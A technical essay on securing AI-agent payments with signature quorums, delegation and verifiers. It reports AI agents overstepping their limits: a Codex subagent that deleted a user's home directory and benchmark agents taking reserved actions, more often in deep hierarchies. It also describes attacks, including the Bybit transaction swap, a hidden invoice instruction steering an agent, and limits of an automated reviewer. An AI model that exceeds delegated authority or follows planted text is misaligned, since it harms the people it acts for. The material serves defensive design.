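The first way is to exploit a program that counts signatures instead of people. If the program adds one for each valid signature, an attacker with a single officer's signature can submit it twice. Discarding identical copies doesn't solve the problem. In ECDSA, which passkeys commonly use, anyone who has a valid signature (r, s) can use the public constant q to compute a second valid one, (r, q − s), without the private key. A dishonest officer can also sign the same payment twice and get two different signatures, because each normally uses a fresh random number. The duplicate-key check in EP-QUORUM catches both tricks, because the officer's public key stays the same.

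The second mistake is accepting a policy that arrives with the request, which EP-QUORUM forbids. Signing a hash of the policy doesn't help if the verifier also takes the list of signers from the request.

In a subtler version, the requester chooses among genuine policies. If the purchasing agent can label a 40,000-euro payment as "office supplies", it may get a policy that requires only one signature. An attacker might also name last year's policy, under which an officer who has since left could still sign. To prevent this, the verifier must obtain the policy independently of the requester. It should keep its own copy, select the rule based on the payment's actual contents and refuse any version older than the newest it has installed. Someone still has to install the first policy and its keys by a route the agent can't influence.

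The third mistake is treating an error as approval. Suppose a program asks the verifier to check a payment and goes ahead if it gets no answer within ten seconds. An attacker can then get a payment through by flooding the directory of officers with traffic so that the verifier can't reach it. At KelpDAO, an attacker used this kind of flooding to cut a signer off from its one uncorrupted source. Missing values can be just as dangerous. If a damaged policy file has no entry for the required number of signatures and the program reads this as zero, it will accept an empty list of signatures.

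The defence is to refuse on error. The verifier releases a payment only after every check has returned an explicit yes, and it treats a timeout, an unreadable field or an unknown type of action as a no. Developers can test this by switching off each component in turn and confirming that no payment leaves. But anyone who can cause errors can now block payments, including urgent ones. The company will want an emergency route for urgent payments that are blocked, and an attacker may cause errors to make people use it.

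### The effective cut

The authority cut calculated earlier counts the signers who can approve a payment. An attacker can also make use of the rules for recovery and for changing the policy, so the number that matters is

κ_eff = min(κ_act, κ_rec, κ_rule)

where κ_act is the smallest number of people who can make the payment by any existing path, κ_rec the smallest number who can make it through recovery, and κ_rule the smallest number who can change the rules and then satisfy the new ones. Replacing the verifier's software counts as changing the rules, even if the policy file stays the same.

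Suppose two officers must sign a payment, three directors must sign a recovery, and one administrator can edit the list of officers. The effective cut is min(2, 3, 1) = 1, because the administrator can add fake officers to the list. Raising the payment quorum to 3-of-5 leaves the effective cut at one. Requiring a second, independent administrator for every edit raises it to two.

Some routes combine people from different groups. Suppose a payment needs signatures from four of five officers, and two administrators together can lower that number but can't add officers. The administrators can't make a payment by themselves, but if they lower the number to one and recruit one of the officers, three people can make a payment that should have needed four.

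The attackers at Binance needed access through at least two engineers, whose credentials and computer they used on the day of the theft. Binance has not reported that either engineer held a key share. The calculation should therefore count the ability to run software near the signing service as a signing right, even when the person who has it never approves payments. Binance says it detected and stopped 57 other attacks with suspected links to North Korea in 2026. A company attacked that often has to plan for the possibility that an attacker controls one engineer's computer at any time.

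If policy changes need the same quorum as the largest payment, two dishonest officers under 2-of-3 can rewrite the policy. They could already have emptied the account, so an attack still takes two officers, but they could also remove the third officer and keep control permanently. Requiring all three officers to approve policy changes would prevent this, but a single lost phone would then stop the company from ever updating the list of officers unless it had a recovery procedure.

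A delay makes recovery safer without adding signers. If a recovery key works only 48 hours after a notice to all officers, and any of them can cancel, a thief with the key also has to keep every officer from reacting. However, one hostile officer could then cancel every genuine recovery. Requiring two officers to agree to a cancellation would prevent that, but a thief would then succeed if two of the three were unreachable, which is also when the company might need the recovery key.

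Such a delay would be harmful when the company needs to withdraw a right, as the four hours at Binance show. The company could let one officer suspend a delegation or a colleague's key immediately, but require the full quorum to restore it. A hostile officer could use this power to stop payments temporarily, but not to make them.

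## Signers who approve something other than what they see

Suppose every payment passes through the verifier, and two honest officers sign for the 40,000 euros on their own phones. The money can still reach a thief if the officers thought they were signing a different payment. The fourth premise of the security argument rules this out by assuming that signers know what they sign. The verifier can't check this premise because it concerns people and screens.

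### Authentic, informed and voluntary signatures

An officer's signature is authentic if her own key produced it for exactly this data. It is informed if she saw and understood the true recipient and amount, and voluntary if nobody forced her. The verifier tests only authenticity, as Schrock states in EP-QUORUM. Even when the policy demands a chain of approvals, a signature doesn't show that the officer saw the earlier approval, understood the payment or agreed freely.

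EP-QUORUM lets an approver sign a refusal, which is final for that request and leaves a permanent record. This helps an approver who is willing to object openly, but probably not one being threatened. Milder pressure is more common. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests from AI assistants, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than trust.

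Landrock and Pedersen gave the demand for informed signatures its usual name in 1998, "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that nobody ever sees what she signs. She signs bits, and she sees what some software makes of them. They propose the requirement

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where F_S stands for everything the signer's computer does to turn the document into a display, F_V for the same process on the side of whoever verifies it, and ≡ for "has the same meaning as". The two displays may look different, as a fax looks different from the original, but they must mean the same at any later time and on any system.

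When an agent makes a payment, a program acts on the signed data, so what the officers see has to match what that program will do. The display can mislead them even if it reads the signed data correctly. A payment page usually looks up the supplier's name from the account number and shows the name. If the supplier list has the wrong account for a supplier, both officers approve a payment to a familiar name and the money goes to someone else. The purchasing agent must therefore not be able to edit the list.

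Lioy and colleagues also require that the display and the signing device receive the same bits. Josang and Alfayyadh add in *Robust WYSIWYS* that signers often don't control the platform that creates their signatures. Both of these points mattered in the Bybit theft.

### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large amount of ether in a wallet that required three signatures to release money. The signers managed the wallet through a web page from a company called Safe and confirmed each transaction on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the private key and has its own screen. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.46 billion from the exchange's wallet, the largest cryptocurrency theft at the time.

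The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to add a short script to the web page. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that the security firm Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure and found no break-in at Bybit. Early analyses had suspected malware on the signers' devices. Three days before the theft, the attackers also placed two programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

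Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the script did when Bybit's staff began a routine transfer:

1. It checked whether the page was handling Bybit's wallet. For everyone else, the page worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the staff had entered.
3. It changed the transaction and sent the altered version to the signer's device.
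4. Once the signer had confirmed, it put the saved copy back, together with a signature that belonged to the altered version.

| Field | What the staff had entered | What the device received |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Another Bybit wallet | The attackers' first program |
| Amount | The ether to be moved | 0 |
| Data | Normally empty for such a transfer | A command named "transfer", with the address of the attackers' second program |
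| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegatecall |

The last field made the attack possible by specifying a delegatecall. An ordinary call sends money or a command to another program, while a delegatecall runs that program's code as if it were the wallet's own, with access to the wallet's stored data. The first item in that data was the address of the code that the wallet runs. The attackers' "transfer" command moved no money and only overwrote this address with that of their second program. The attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, because the wallet lets anyone submit a transaction with valid signatures. The wallet confirmed that the three signatures were valid and carried out the command. From then on it ran the attackers' code, which had functions for emptying it.

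According to CertiK, a blockchain security company, Bybit's chief executive Ben Zhou signed last. He said afterwards that the web address was genuine and the page showed the correct recipient, but that he had not checked the data on his device before signing. What the other signers saw is less certain. Rivas and colleagues assume they also saw the intended transfer. If so, Safe's server would have stored a transfer with a signature that didn't match it. Safe has since added a check that rejects such mismatches, which would have stopped this script, but attackers who control the page could instead have stored the altered transaction and displayed the original.

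Reading the device's screen might not have been enough. Some hardware wallets display a transaction like this one field by field. Others can't, so their owners have to sign blind, unable to read what the data means. Even with the fields displayed, a signer would have had to notice a 1 in place of a 0 and interpret a long string of characters. Bybit had also signed a legitimate delegatecall five weeks earlier, so a signer who noticed the 1 could have taken it for routine.

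An independent calculation of the hash would have exposed the substitution, because the hash of the intended transfer would have differed from the one on the hardware wallet. The first signer could then have stopped the theft. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends computing the hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing the two byte by byte, though the security firm notes that it is guessing at some of Bybit's procedures. The check works only if the details entered on the second computer don't come from the suspect web page.

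A fixed rule could have stopped the Bybit attack without relying on the signers' attention. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with a policy, and a simpler wallet that can make transfers but no delegatecalls. With that wallet, Bybit would have needed another way to do what it had used its earlier delegatecall for. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) describes a design for exchanges in which any change to a wallet's code goes through a separate procedure, so an approval for a withdrawal can't authorize a code change.

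Bybit's authority cut was three, but the attackers didn't corrupt any signers. All the signers relied on the same web page, so the attackers only needed to compromise one developer's computer at a supplier. Radiant Capital, a lending platform, had lost about $50 million in much the same way in October 2024, although its staff had reviewed and simulated the transactions beforehand.

### One payment, several descriptions

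The coordinator, the software that distributes a request and collects the signatures, can also show each officer something different. Schrock points out that all the signatures remain valid if it does. Suppose it tells one officer that the 40,000 euros are a deposit and the other that they are the final instalment. Both sign the same action hash, for the same account and amount, and the verifier accepts the quorum. If, after recording their decisions, the officers had compared what they were shown, they would have noticed the contradiction.

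One defence is to have each officer sign the description too. Her phone hashes the text it displayed and includes the hash in the signed data, and the verifier rejects a quorum whose description hashes differ. Schrock recommends a weaker version, in which the verifier reports differences between what the approvers signed. Either version fails if the coordinator supplies both the text and the hash, since it could display one text and hash another. The software that displays and hashes the text must therefore run on the officers' phones and come from a source the coordinator doesn't control.

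Approval screens often include an explanation written by the agent that wants the approval. How much this tells an officer depends on how likely the agent was to write it in each case:

odds of a bad payment after reading = odds before × P(explanation | bad payment) / P(explanation | good payment)

If a manipulated agent would give the same reassuring explanation as a sound one, the fraction is 1 and the officer learns nothing from it. An honest mistake has a similar effect, because an agent that misread the invoice will repeat the error when it describes the payment.

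Anthropic drew this conclusion for an automated reviewer in Claude Code, its coding agent. The reviewer is a language model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but neither the agent's explanations nor the results its tools return. When Anthropic included them, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond the user's instructions. But without them, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

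Human officers need more context than that, but they can get it elsewhere. The approval page could show the recipient and amount from the stored request, along with the invoice from the accounting system, and display the agent's explanation separately, labeled as a claim.

### How closely people look

Correct information helps only if the officers read it. There is little data on people who sign for large payments, but a good deal on programmers, whose coding agents ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. This doesn't prove the users were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were willing to say no to it.

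Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the agent. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated reviewer the default in its product. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways. A finance officer who approves two large payments a week and is accountable for them could do much better than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

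The tired human testers would also have added little to an automated check. The automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the share of commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who don't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these seven. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people were happy to allow. Without it, the share is still 32%, and 12 of 34 people let the assistant read private messages. These participants spent about eight seconds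 on each action.

Fewer prompts did not seem to lead to better decisions, which suggests that fatigue was not the main problem. In another group, participants first set rules for four kinds of action and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. When asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time. Yan cautions that this rate is not strictly comparable with the first group's, because these participants saw a prompt only where their own rule was to ask. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

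Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the users had switched to approving everything automatically, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes everything in the script.

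### A second reviewer

A quorum should help with inattention, because a bad payment fails if either officer catches it. The loss of responsibility that Schrock warns about could cancel this benefit. He cites no measurements, but it is easy to calculate how large the effect would have to be. Suppose that an officer who signs alone catches a bad payment with probability q, and that with a colleague each of them catches it with the lower probability q′. If they miss things independently, the pair does worse than the single officer when

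q′ < 1 − √(1 − q)

For q = 0.5 the limit is 0.29, so adding a second officer lowers the overall chance of catching the payment only if each officer's own chance falls by more than two fifths. For the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, the limit is about 7%. Two reviewers at the late-session rate of 5% would together catch 9.75%, less than one reviewer would catch at the average rate.

Real officers are unlikely to miss things independently if they read the same page. At Bybit, the three signers all missed the same substitution.

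### Defences on the screen

A separate device helps if it receives the full request and works out the meaning itself. A phone that gets its text from the same server as the web page will repeat the page's false description. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* therefore has independent signers decode the exact bytes and compare the effects with what the customer asked for, without relying on any display.

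Readable formats make it easier for signers to see what they are approving. EIP-712, an Ethereum standard, divides the signed message into named fields that a wallet can display. But in the Bybit attack, the dangerous command was nested inside one of these fields, and the standard doesn't specify how wallets should decode such commands.

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, studied how people understand signing requests. Of 50 wallet users, 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at details such as the expiry time. In a simulation with 30 people, 40% would have signed a phishing request. Qin and Duan then built a prototype that explains each request in plain language and marks its risk in green, yellow or red. In an experiment with 128 participants, people who used the prototype identified risky requests more accurately than people with an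 ordinary wallet screen, and found the task less tiring.

Some of this improvement may come from participants following the colours rather than understanding the requests. A participant who rejects everything marked red will score well but won't be able to tell when the decoder gets a request wrong. The participants also had no money at stake.

Simulation shows what a transaction would do before anyone signs it. The simulator must use the data that the device is about to sign, because a compromised page can send the harmless original to the simulator and a different transaction to the device. The result also holds only for the moment of the test, so it may be out of date by the time the signatures are used. In the theft from the crypto exchange Drift, attackers collected signatures weeks before they used them.

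Comparing hashes is the most reliable way to detect a substitution, if someone compares the whole hash. A typical hash has 64 hexadecimal digits, and people are tempted to check only the first and last four. Those eight digits have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an attacker to search by computer for a transaction that matches them. Having the second device scan and compare the hash would be better. Matching hashes show only that the officers are signing the request they checked, not that the invoice behind it is genuine or that the signed data is complete.

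### Defences against inattention

Schrock recommends recording when each approver received a request, first opened it and signed it. A company could then disregard an approval that came two seconds after the officer opened the page. The coordinator supplies these times, so a dishonest coordinator can invent them. Even if the times are accurate, a very short one is good evidence that the officer didn't read the request, but a long one proves little because she may have left the page open while doing something else.

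A more direct test is to plant false requests and count how many the officers catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests for people who supervise agents. If an officer catches all of 20 planted payments, the company can be 95% confident that she catches at least 86% of payments like them, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The verifier must be able to identify the planted requests and refuse them even if the officers approve them, but neither the officers nor the agent should be able to distinguish them from real ones. Real attackers may be more careful than whoever writes the tests, so the catch rate for real attacks could be lower.

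*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that the reviewer not benefit from the approval. In the finance company, an officer whose bonus depends on closing the deal with the supplier should not be one of the two who sign for it.

The number of requests matters too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in a response to a US government consultation, argued for sending only uncertain or higher-impact actions to human reviewers. Schrock requires quorums to be reserved for rare actions with serious consequences. The assistant agent's limit of 5,000 euros serves this purpose, because requests to buy office chairs never reach the officers. They should see few enough payments to open every invoice, and they could phone the supplier on a number already on file before sending money to a new account.

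## Abuse of delegated signing rights

Nobody reviews the assistant agent's small payments one by one, so the company relies on the limits of the agent's grant, which allows payments of up to 5,000 euros each for one week. The fifth premise of the security argument is that delegated rights like these never grow.

### Delegating, lending a key and impersonating

An officer who wants help could give the assistant her private key. The assistant could then sign anything she can, including an approval of the 40,000-euro payment, and the record would show her signature. To revoke this right, she would have to replace the key, because she can't know who has copied it.

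Impersonation is a milder version of this. A server issues the assistant a credential in the officer's name, perhaps for one hour and only for payments. This limits the damage, but the record still doesn't show whether the officer or the assistant acted. With delegation, the assistant has its own key, and the officer signs a grant that names the assistant. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard for web services, has a field for the party acting on someone else's behalf. *HDP*, the protocol for recording which human delegated what, describes Token Exchange as the existing standard closest to its own purpose.

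A grant should also separate the rights to act, to sign and to delegate further. For example, it could let an officer's assistant make small payments but not sign for the officer in a quorum.

Delegating signing rights can lower the authority cut. If two officers let the same assistant sign for them, the assistant can fill a 2-of-3 quorum alone. The same happens when an officer lets a fellow officer sign for her during a holiday, and the forgotten permission at Ronin was also a right to sign. A verifier that accepts delegated signatures must therefore identify the key that made each one and count that key only once. It would be simpler to forbid delegating signing rights and enrol a fourth officer to cover holidays.

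Forbidding an assistant to delegate its right to sign payments doesn't stop it from making payments at another agent's request. The ban keeps the other agent from getting its own credential, so the verifier sees only the assistant and can't tell who requested the payment.

### The attenuation rule

Attenuation means that a right may become narrower as people or agents pass it on, but never wider. Let Sᵢ be the set of actions that link i of a chain permits, and Tᵢ the time when that link expires. Each new link must satisfy

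Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ and Tᵢ₊₁ ≤ Tᵢ

The assistant's grant depends on the officer's own rights. If the company removes her from its list on Tuesday, the grant should end on Tuesday too, even if it was set to expire on Friday. The verifier therefore has to check her rights when a payment arrives, because they may have changed since she signed.

The rule limits each link but not the total across links. Suppose the officer had given the assistant a total budget of 5,000 euros for the week, and the assistant passed the full budget on to each of ten other agents. Every link would comply with the rule, but together the agents could spend 50,000 euros. To prevent this, the verifier must keep one running total for the officer's original grant and count every payment in the chain toward it. The actual grant sets no limit on total spending, so at one payment a minute, the assistant could spend 50.4 million euros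 in a week if the account held that much.

### A macaroon for the assistant

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential whose permissions any holder can narrow without asking anyone. The credential uses HMAC, a hash function that computes a digest from a secret key and a message. Someone who sees the message and the digest can't feasibly work out the key.

The company's verifier has a root key K that it never shares. It creates a macaroon for the payments that the officer may make alone, with a random identifier, and calculates

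t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

The officer receives the identifier and t₀. Before giving the macaroon to her assistant, she adds two restrictions, using each digest as the key for the next:

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "amount ≤ 5,000 euros")

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "date ≤ 12 June")

The assistant gets the identifier, the text of both restrictions and t₂. The officer keeps t₀ and t₁ secret. When the assistant requests a payment, the verifier recalculates the chain from K using the listed restrictions and checks that the result is t₂. It then checks the amount and the date.

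Suppose the assistant wants another agent to buy only office chairs. It computes t₃ = HMAC(t₂, "item = office chairs") and hands over the longer list with t₃ in place of t₂.

Removing a restriction is much harder. A macaroon without the date would have to end in t₁, which the assistant has never seen. It has t₂, which was produced using t₁ as the key, but an HMAC key can't be recovered from its digest. Changing 5,000 to 50,000 would require t₀, which the assistant can't recover either. It can append "amount ≤ 50,000 euros", but the limit of 5,000 still applies because the verifier requires every restriction to hold.

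This protection depends on keeping the earlier digests away from the assistant. If the officer stores her own macaroon on the server where the assistant runs, the assistant can use t₀ directly. The mathematics is well supported, since López-Alt (2013) proved the security of several versions of macaroons in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. For example, the officer might require the company's supplier registry to confirm each recipient. Her software picks a fresh key and encrypts two copies of it. One copy is encrypted for the registry, together with the condition to check, and the other is encrypted under the current digest so that the verifier can recover the key. The registry checks the recipient and uses the key to make a second macaroon, which may be valid for only a minute. The assistant has to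 submit both macaroons, and it first binds the second to the first so that a dishonest party that receives them can't reuse the proof with a macaroon of its own.

A plain macaroon works for anyone who copies it, unless a restriction ties it to a particular network address or key. It is also poor evidence in a dispute, because checking it requires K, and anyone who has K can create any macaroon. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the officer or the verifier's operator set a limit. Its main advantage is speed. In tests by Birgisson and colleagues, one HMAC took about 3 microseconds and one RSA signature took 458.

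### Chains of signatures

Public-key signatures let outsiders check the delegation chain. The officer signs a grant that contains the assistant's public key and the limits on the assistant's authority. The assistant signs a narrower grant that contains the chair-buying agent's public key, and that agent signs the payment. Anyone with the officer's public key can check the first grant, then use the key in each grant to check the next signature. A thief who copies the grants can't use them without the last agent's private key.

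Valid signatures don't guarantee attenuation, however. If the officer allowed only 5,000 euros, the assistant can still validly sign a grant for 50,000, so the verifier has to check it against the officer's limit. Comparing two grants can be difficult, for instance if one permits "office furniture" and the next "chairs and lamps". It is easier to check the payment against every grant in the chain and refuse it unless all of them allow it. This gives the same result as the macaroon's list of restrictions.

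It also matters who creates each key pair. In the version that Birgisson and colleagues outline, the delegator creates a key pair and gives it to the recipient. The delegator could keep a copy, so a later signature wouldn't prove which of the two had signed. The recipient can remove this doubt by creating the pair and sending only the public key.

The first version of *HDP* records a delegation chain without giving each agent a key. Its token starts with the human's authorization, including the scope and an expiry time. Each agent that passes on the task adds an entry with its name and a summary of the action. Each entry's signature covers the original authorization and all earlier entries, so altering an entry invalidates its signature and every later one.

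All of these signatures come from the issuer's key, so an entry proves only that someone with access to that key recorded the step. The named agent may have had nothing to do with it. If every agent has a copy of the key, each of them can forge entries and even the human's authorization. If a central service holds the key, agents must contact it whenever they delegate, and the service needs another way to identify the agent making each request. The next version is meant to give each agent its own key.

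The token has no field for limits on individual entries, so it can't show that the assistant gave another agent less authority than it had itself. Its seven required checks also don't compare the action with the scope the human approved. A payment of 50,000 euros under a 5,000-euro authorization would pass all seven, so another program has to enforce the limit. The protocol isn't meant to do this, since its purpose is to keep a record.

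An agent can also delete the last entry in the record undetected, because no remaining signature covers it and the shorter chain still passes every check. *HDP* claims to detect the removal of any entry, which is true of entries in the middle but not of the last one. A verifier could detect this deletion by requiring the final entry to name whoever submits the token, once agents have keys to prove who they are.

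### The confused deputy

An attacker can abuse a delegated right without expanding it. Norm Hardy gave the standard example in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which also held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change this file, but the compiler used the right it had from the system's operator to carry out the request, and overwrote the billing records.

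An assistant agent can make the same mistake with an invoice. Suppose an attacker sends a 3,900-euro bill for chairs, with hidden text instructing the reader to use a new bank account. The assistant follows the instruction and requests the payment.

The verifier finds the officer's genuine signature on the grant and the assistant's genuine signature on the payment. The amount is below 5,000 euros, the week isn't over, and the action hash matches. The payment passes every check because the officer did authorize the assistant and the assistant did request the payment. The attacker didn't need a key or a grant. *HDP* acknowledges the same limit in its own protocol, which can't detect when planted text leads a legitimate agent to add a genuine entry with a misleading summary.

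Hardy's remedy was to require whoever requests an action to supply the right to perform it. If the user had needed to give the compiler the right to write to the output file, he could not have named the billing file, because he had no right to write to it. The finance company could apply this by creating a separate grant for each order, in this case permitting one payment of up to 3,900 euros to the supplier's account on file. The agent that reads the invoice would receive only this grant, so if the hidden text led it to request payment to a different account, the verifier would refuse.

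This works only if someone fixes the recipient before the agent reads the invoice and the agent can't access the wider weekly grant. The assistant could derive a narrow macaroon for each order and start a separate agent to handle that order. A new supplier has no account on file, so a person would have to add one. Requiring the supplier registry's confirmation would protect the weekly grant in a similar way, provided the assistant can't edit the registry. Even then, a planted instruction could make an agent pay a real supplier for chairs that nobody ordered.

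### Limits passed from agent to agent

Agents can also exceed their limits without being attacked. In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorized.

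Xu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often agents exceed the authority a user has delegated to them. In each of its 600 office tasks, the agents must do some preparatory work but need the user's approval before taking other actions. One task is to check supplier payments and draft a batch without issuing any. The agents have the tools for both the preparatory work and the actions that need approval, so they can overstep by finishing the job. They pass the user's limits on in ordinary language, without signed grants.

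The same tasks went to a single agent, to groups of two to eight equal agents, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work among agents below them. The table gives averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Group of equals | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
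| Hierarchy, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Adding a third level of supervisors barely raised the completion rate but raised the violation rate by 8 points. Groups of eight equal agents had as many working agents as the largest hierarchy but hardly any violations, so the number of agents doesn't explain the difference.

Xu and colleagues argue that supervisors lose the user's limits when they restate a task, but their figures only partly support this. With Qwen3.7 Plus in the deepest hierarchy, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the language model that judged the transcripts found the limit weakened or missing in only 1.3%. So in most of the violations, the agent apparently still had the limit and broke it. The judge missed about a sixth of the losses that human raters found, which is far too few to explain the gap. By contrast,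 GPT-5.6 Sol lost the limit in 44.7% of its multi-agent runs but took reserved actions in at most 1.5% of tasks in any arrangement.

Hierarchies that mixed models took reserved actions more often than those using a single model. The rate was 1.0% of tasks with only Sol and about 9.4% with only the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, but 24.9% when Sol supervised and Nano did the work. Sol often left the limit out when it delegated, and Nano was more likely than Sol to take reserved actions without it. A company that tested the two models separately would miss this problem.

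Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. In both, a separate agent turned the user's request into rules that allowed each tool immediately, only after approval, or never. One defence stored these rules outside the team and checked every action against them. The other used attenuation, passing the rules down with the task and letting each agent narrow but never widen them.

Attenuation stopped every reserved action, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls that the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. Supervisors couldn't foresee what the agents below them would need, so they narrowed the rules too far. Checking against the original request let some reserved actions through but blocked at most 3.5% of the required calls. Software automatically approved every confirmation request in these runs, so a careful person might have stopped some of the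 remaining violations.

For the finance company, this favours checking each payment against the officer's original grant, which both a macaroon and a signed chain preserve word for word. Agents further down the chain should add only restrictions they can judge well, such as an order number. The benchmark contained no planted instructions, so it doesn't test how well either defence works against a confused deputy.

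### Delegated Ethereum accounts

The largest body of data on abused delegations comes from cryptocurrency. A single private key controls an ordinary Ethereum account, which contains no program. Since May 2025, a rule called EIP-7702 has let the key's owner sign an authorization that names a program by its address. The account then runs that program as its own code, with full access to its money, and the private key still works. The delegations in the Binance theft were of this type.

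The authorization includes a nonce and identifies the blockchain, but it sets no maximum amount, permitted recipient or expiry date. A well-written program can impose these limits itself, but the signer has to know that it does, and wallets often show only a short summary such as "upgrade account".

In *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts*, Huang, Liu and colleagues examined about 3.66 million authorizations on seven blockchains up to mid-July 2025. They searched for programs that forward money to someone else as soon as it arrives, and reviewed every match by hand. They classified 793 programs as malicious, and 63% of all authorizations pointed to one of these. nullteilerfrei's *CrimeEnjoyor* (2026), a blog post by a self-described newcomer to the subject, reports that the share has since grown, with over 97% of delegations leading to a single family of theft programs by late 2025.

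These figures don't mean that most people who delegate get robbed, because a thief who already has an account's private key can sign the authorization himself and use the program to collect whatever arrives later. The trading firm Wintermute published the code of one such program with a warning that criminals use it to sweep money from "compromised addresses", which suggests that many of the keys had already leaked. The small losses also suggest this. Huang and colleagues found 2.3 million malicious authorizations and total losses of about $2.4 million, or roughly one dollar per authorization, so most of the accounts were probably almost empty.

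The evidence on leaked keys is thin, though. Huang and colleagues assume that attackers don't have the private keys and trick owners into signing, and neither source counts how many accounts were taken over in each way. Some owners certainly lose money by being tricked. nullteilerfrei describes a theft of around $3 million in June 2026, in which attackers seem to have compromised the website of Polymarket, a betting platform. The program they used could also take money that was already in an account.

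An EIP-7702 delegation can also allow more later than it did when it was signed. Huang and colleagues found 500 delegated addresses that contained no program. Anyone can calculate a program's address before publishing it, so an attacker can get a signature for an empty address, which may look harmless even to a careful signer, and put the theft code there afterwards.

A delegation also covers every role the account has elsewhere. In one attack, a malicious program used the identity of an account that controlled other programs and made them sell tokens to the attacker far below their value. The attack affected eleven programs.

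Some other wallet programs accidentally gave strangers control of accounts. These programs record their owner only once, when they are published, so an account that delegates to one later has no recorded owner. The first person to claim the role gets it. The earliest theft program that nullteilerfrei examined has a similar flaw, which lets anyone replace the thief's address with their own.

### Withdrawing a right

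A grant can come to permit more actions even if nobody changes it. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that at first allows only reading and later adds a delete command. An old macaroon that doesn't restrict the type of operation would then permit deletion. If the finance company adds loans to the actions its verifier handles, a grant limited only by amount would cover loans of up to 5,000 euros. Grants should therefore list the actions they permit, and the verifier should refuse new types of action under old grants.

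Short expiry is the simplest way to end a right. If someone steals the one-week grant at a random moment, it has three and a half days left on average. Hourly grants reduce this to 30 minutes, but the week then needs 168 of them. No officer will sign that many, so a program has to issue them, and withdrawing the right means stopping that program. An attacker who controls the program can renew the right indefinitely.

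*HDP* relies on expiry, after 24 hours by default, and on tying each token to one session. It has no list of withdrawn tokens, so a verifier can work offline, but an officer who changes her mind can't cancel a token before it expires. *HDP* recommends lifetimes of minutes where more security is needed.

A revocation list takes effect sooner. The officer reports the grant as revoked, and the verifier checks every link of the chain against the list before each payment. If the verifier refuses to pay whenever it can't get a current list, an attacker can't revive a revoked grant by blocking access to the list. If the verifier stores a separate root key for each macaroon, it can instead delete the key for the officer's macaroon. This cancels her macaroon and every version derived from it, including those she wanted to keep.

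To be able to withdraw only the chair-buying agent's right, the assistant could have added a restriction that requires recent proof from a status service. The service would confirm about every minute that the right was still valid, and stop once someone withdrew it. The agent would then lose its right within about a minute, while the assistant's own macaroon would still work.

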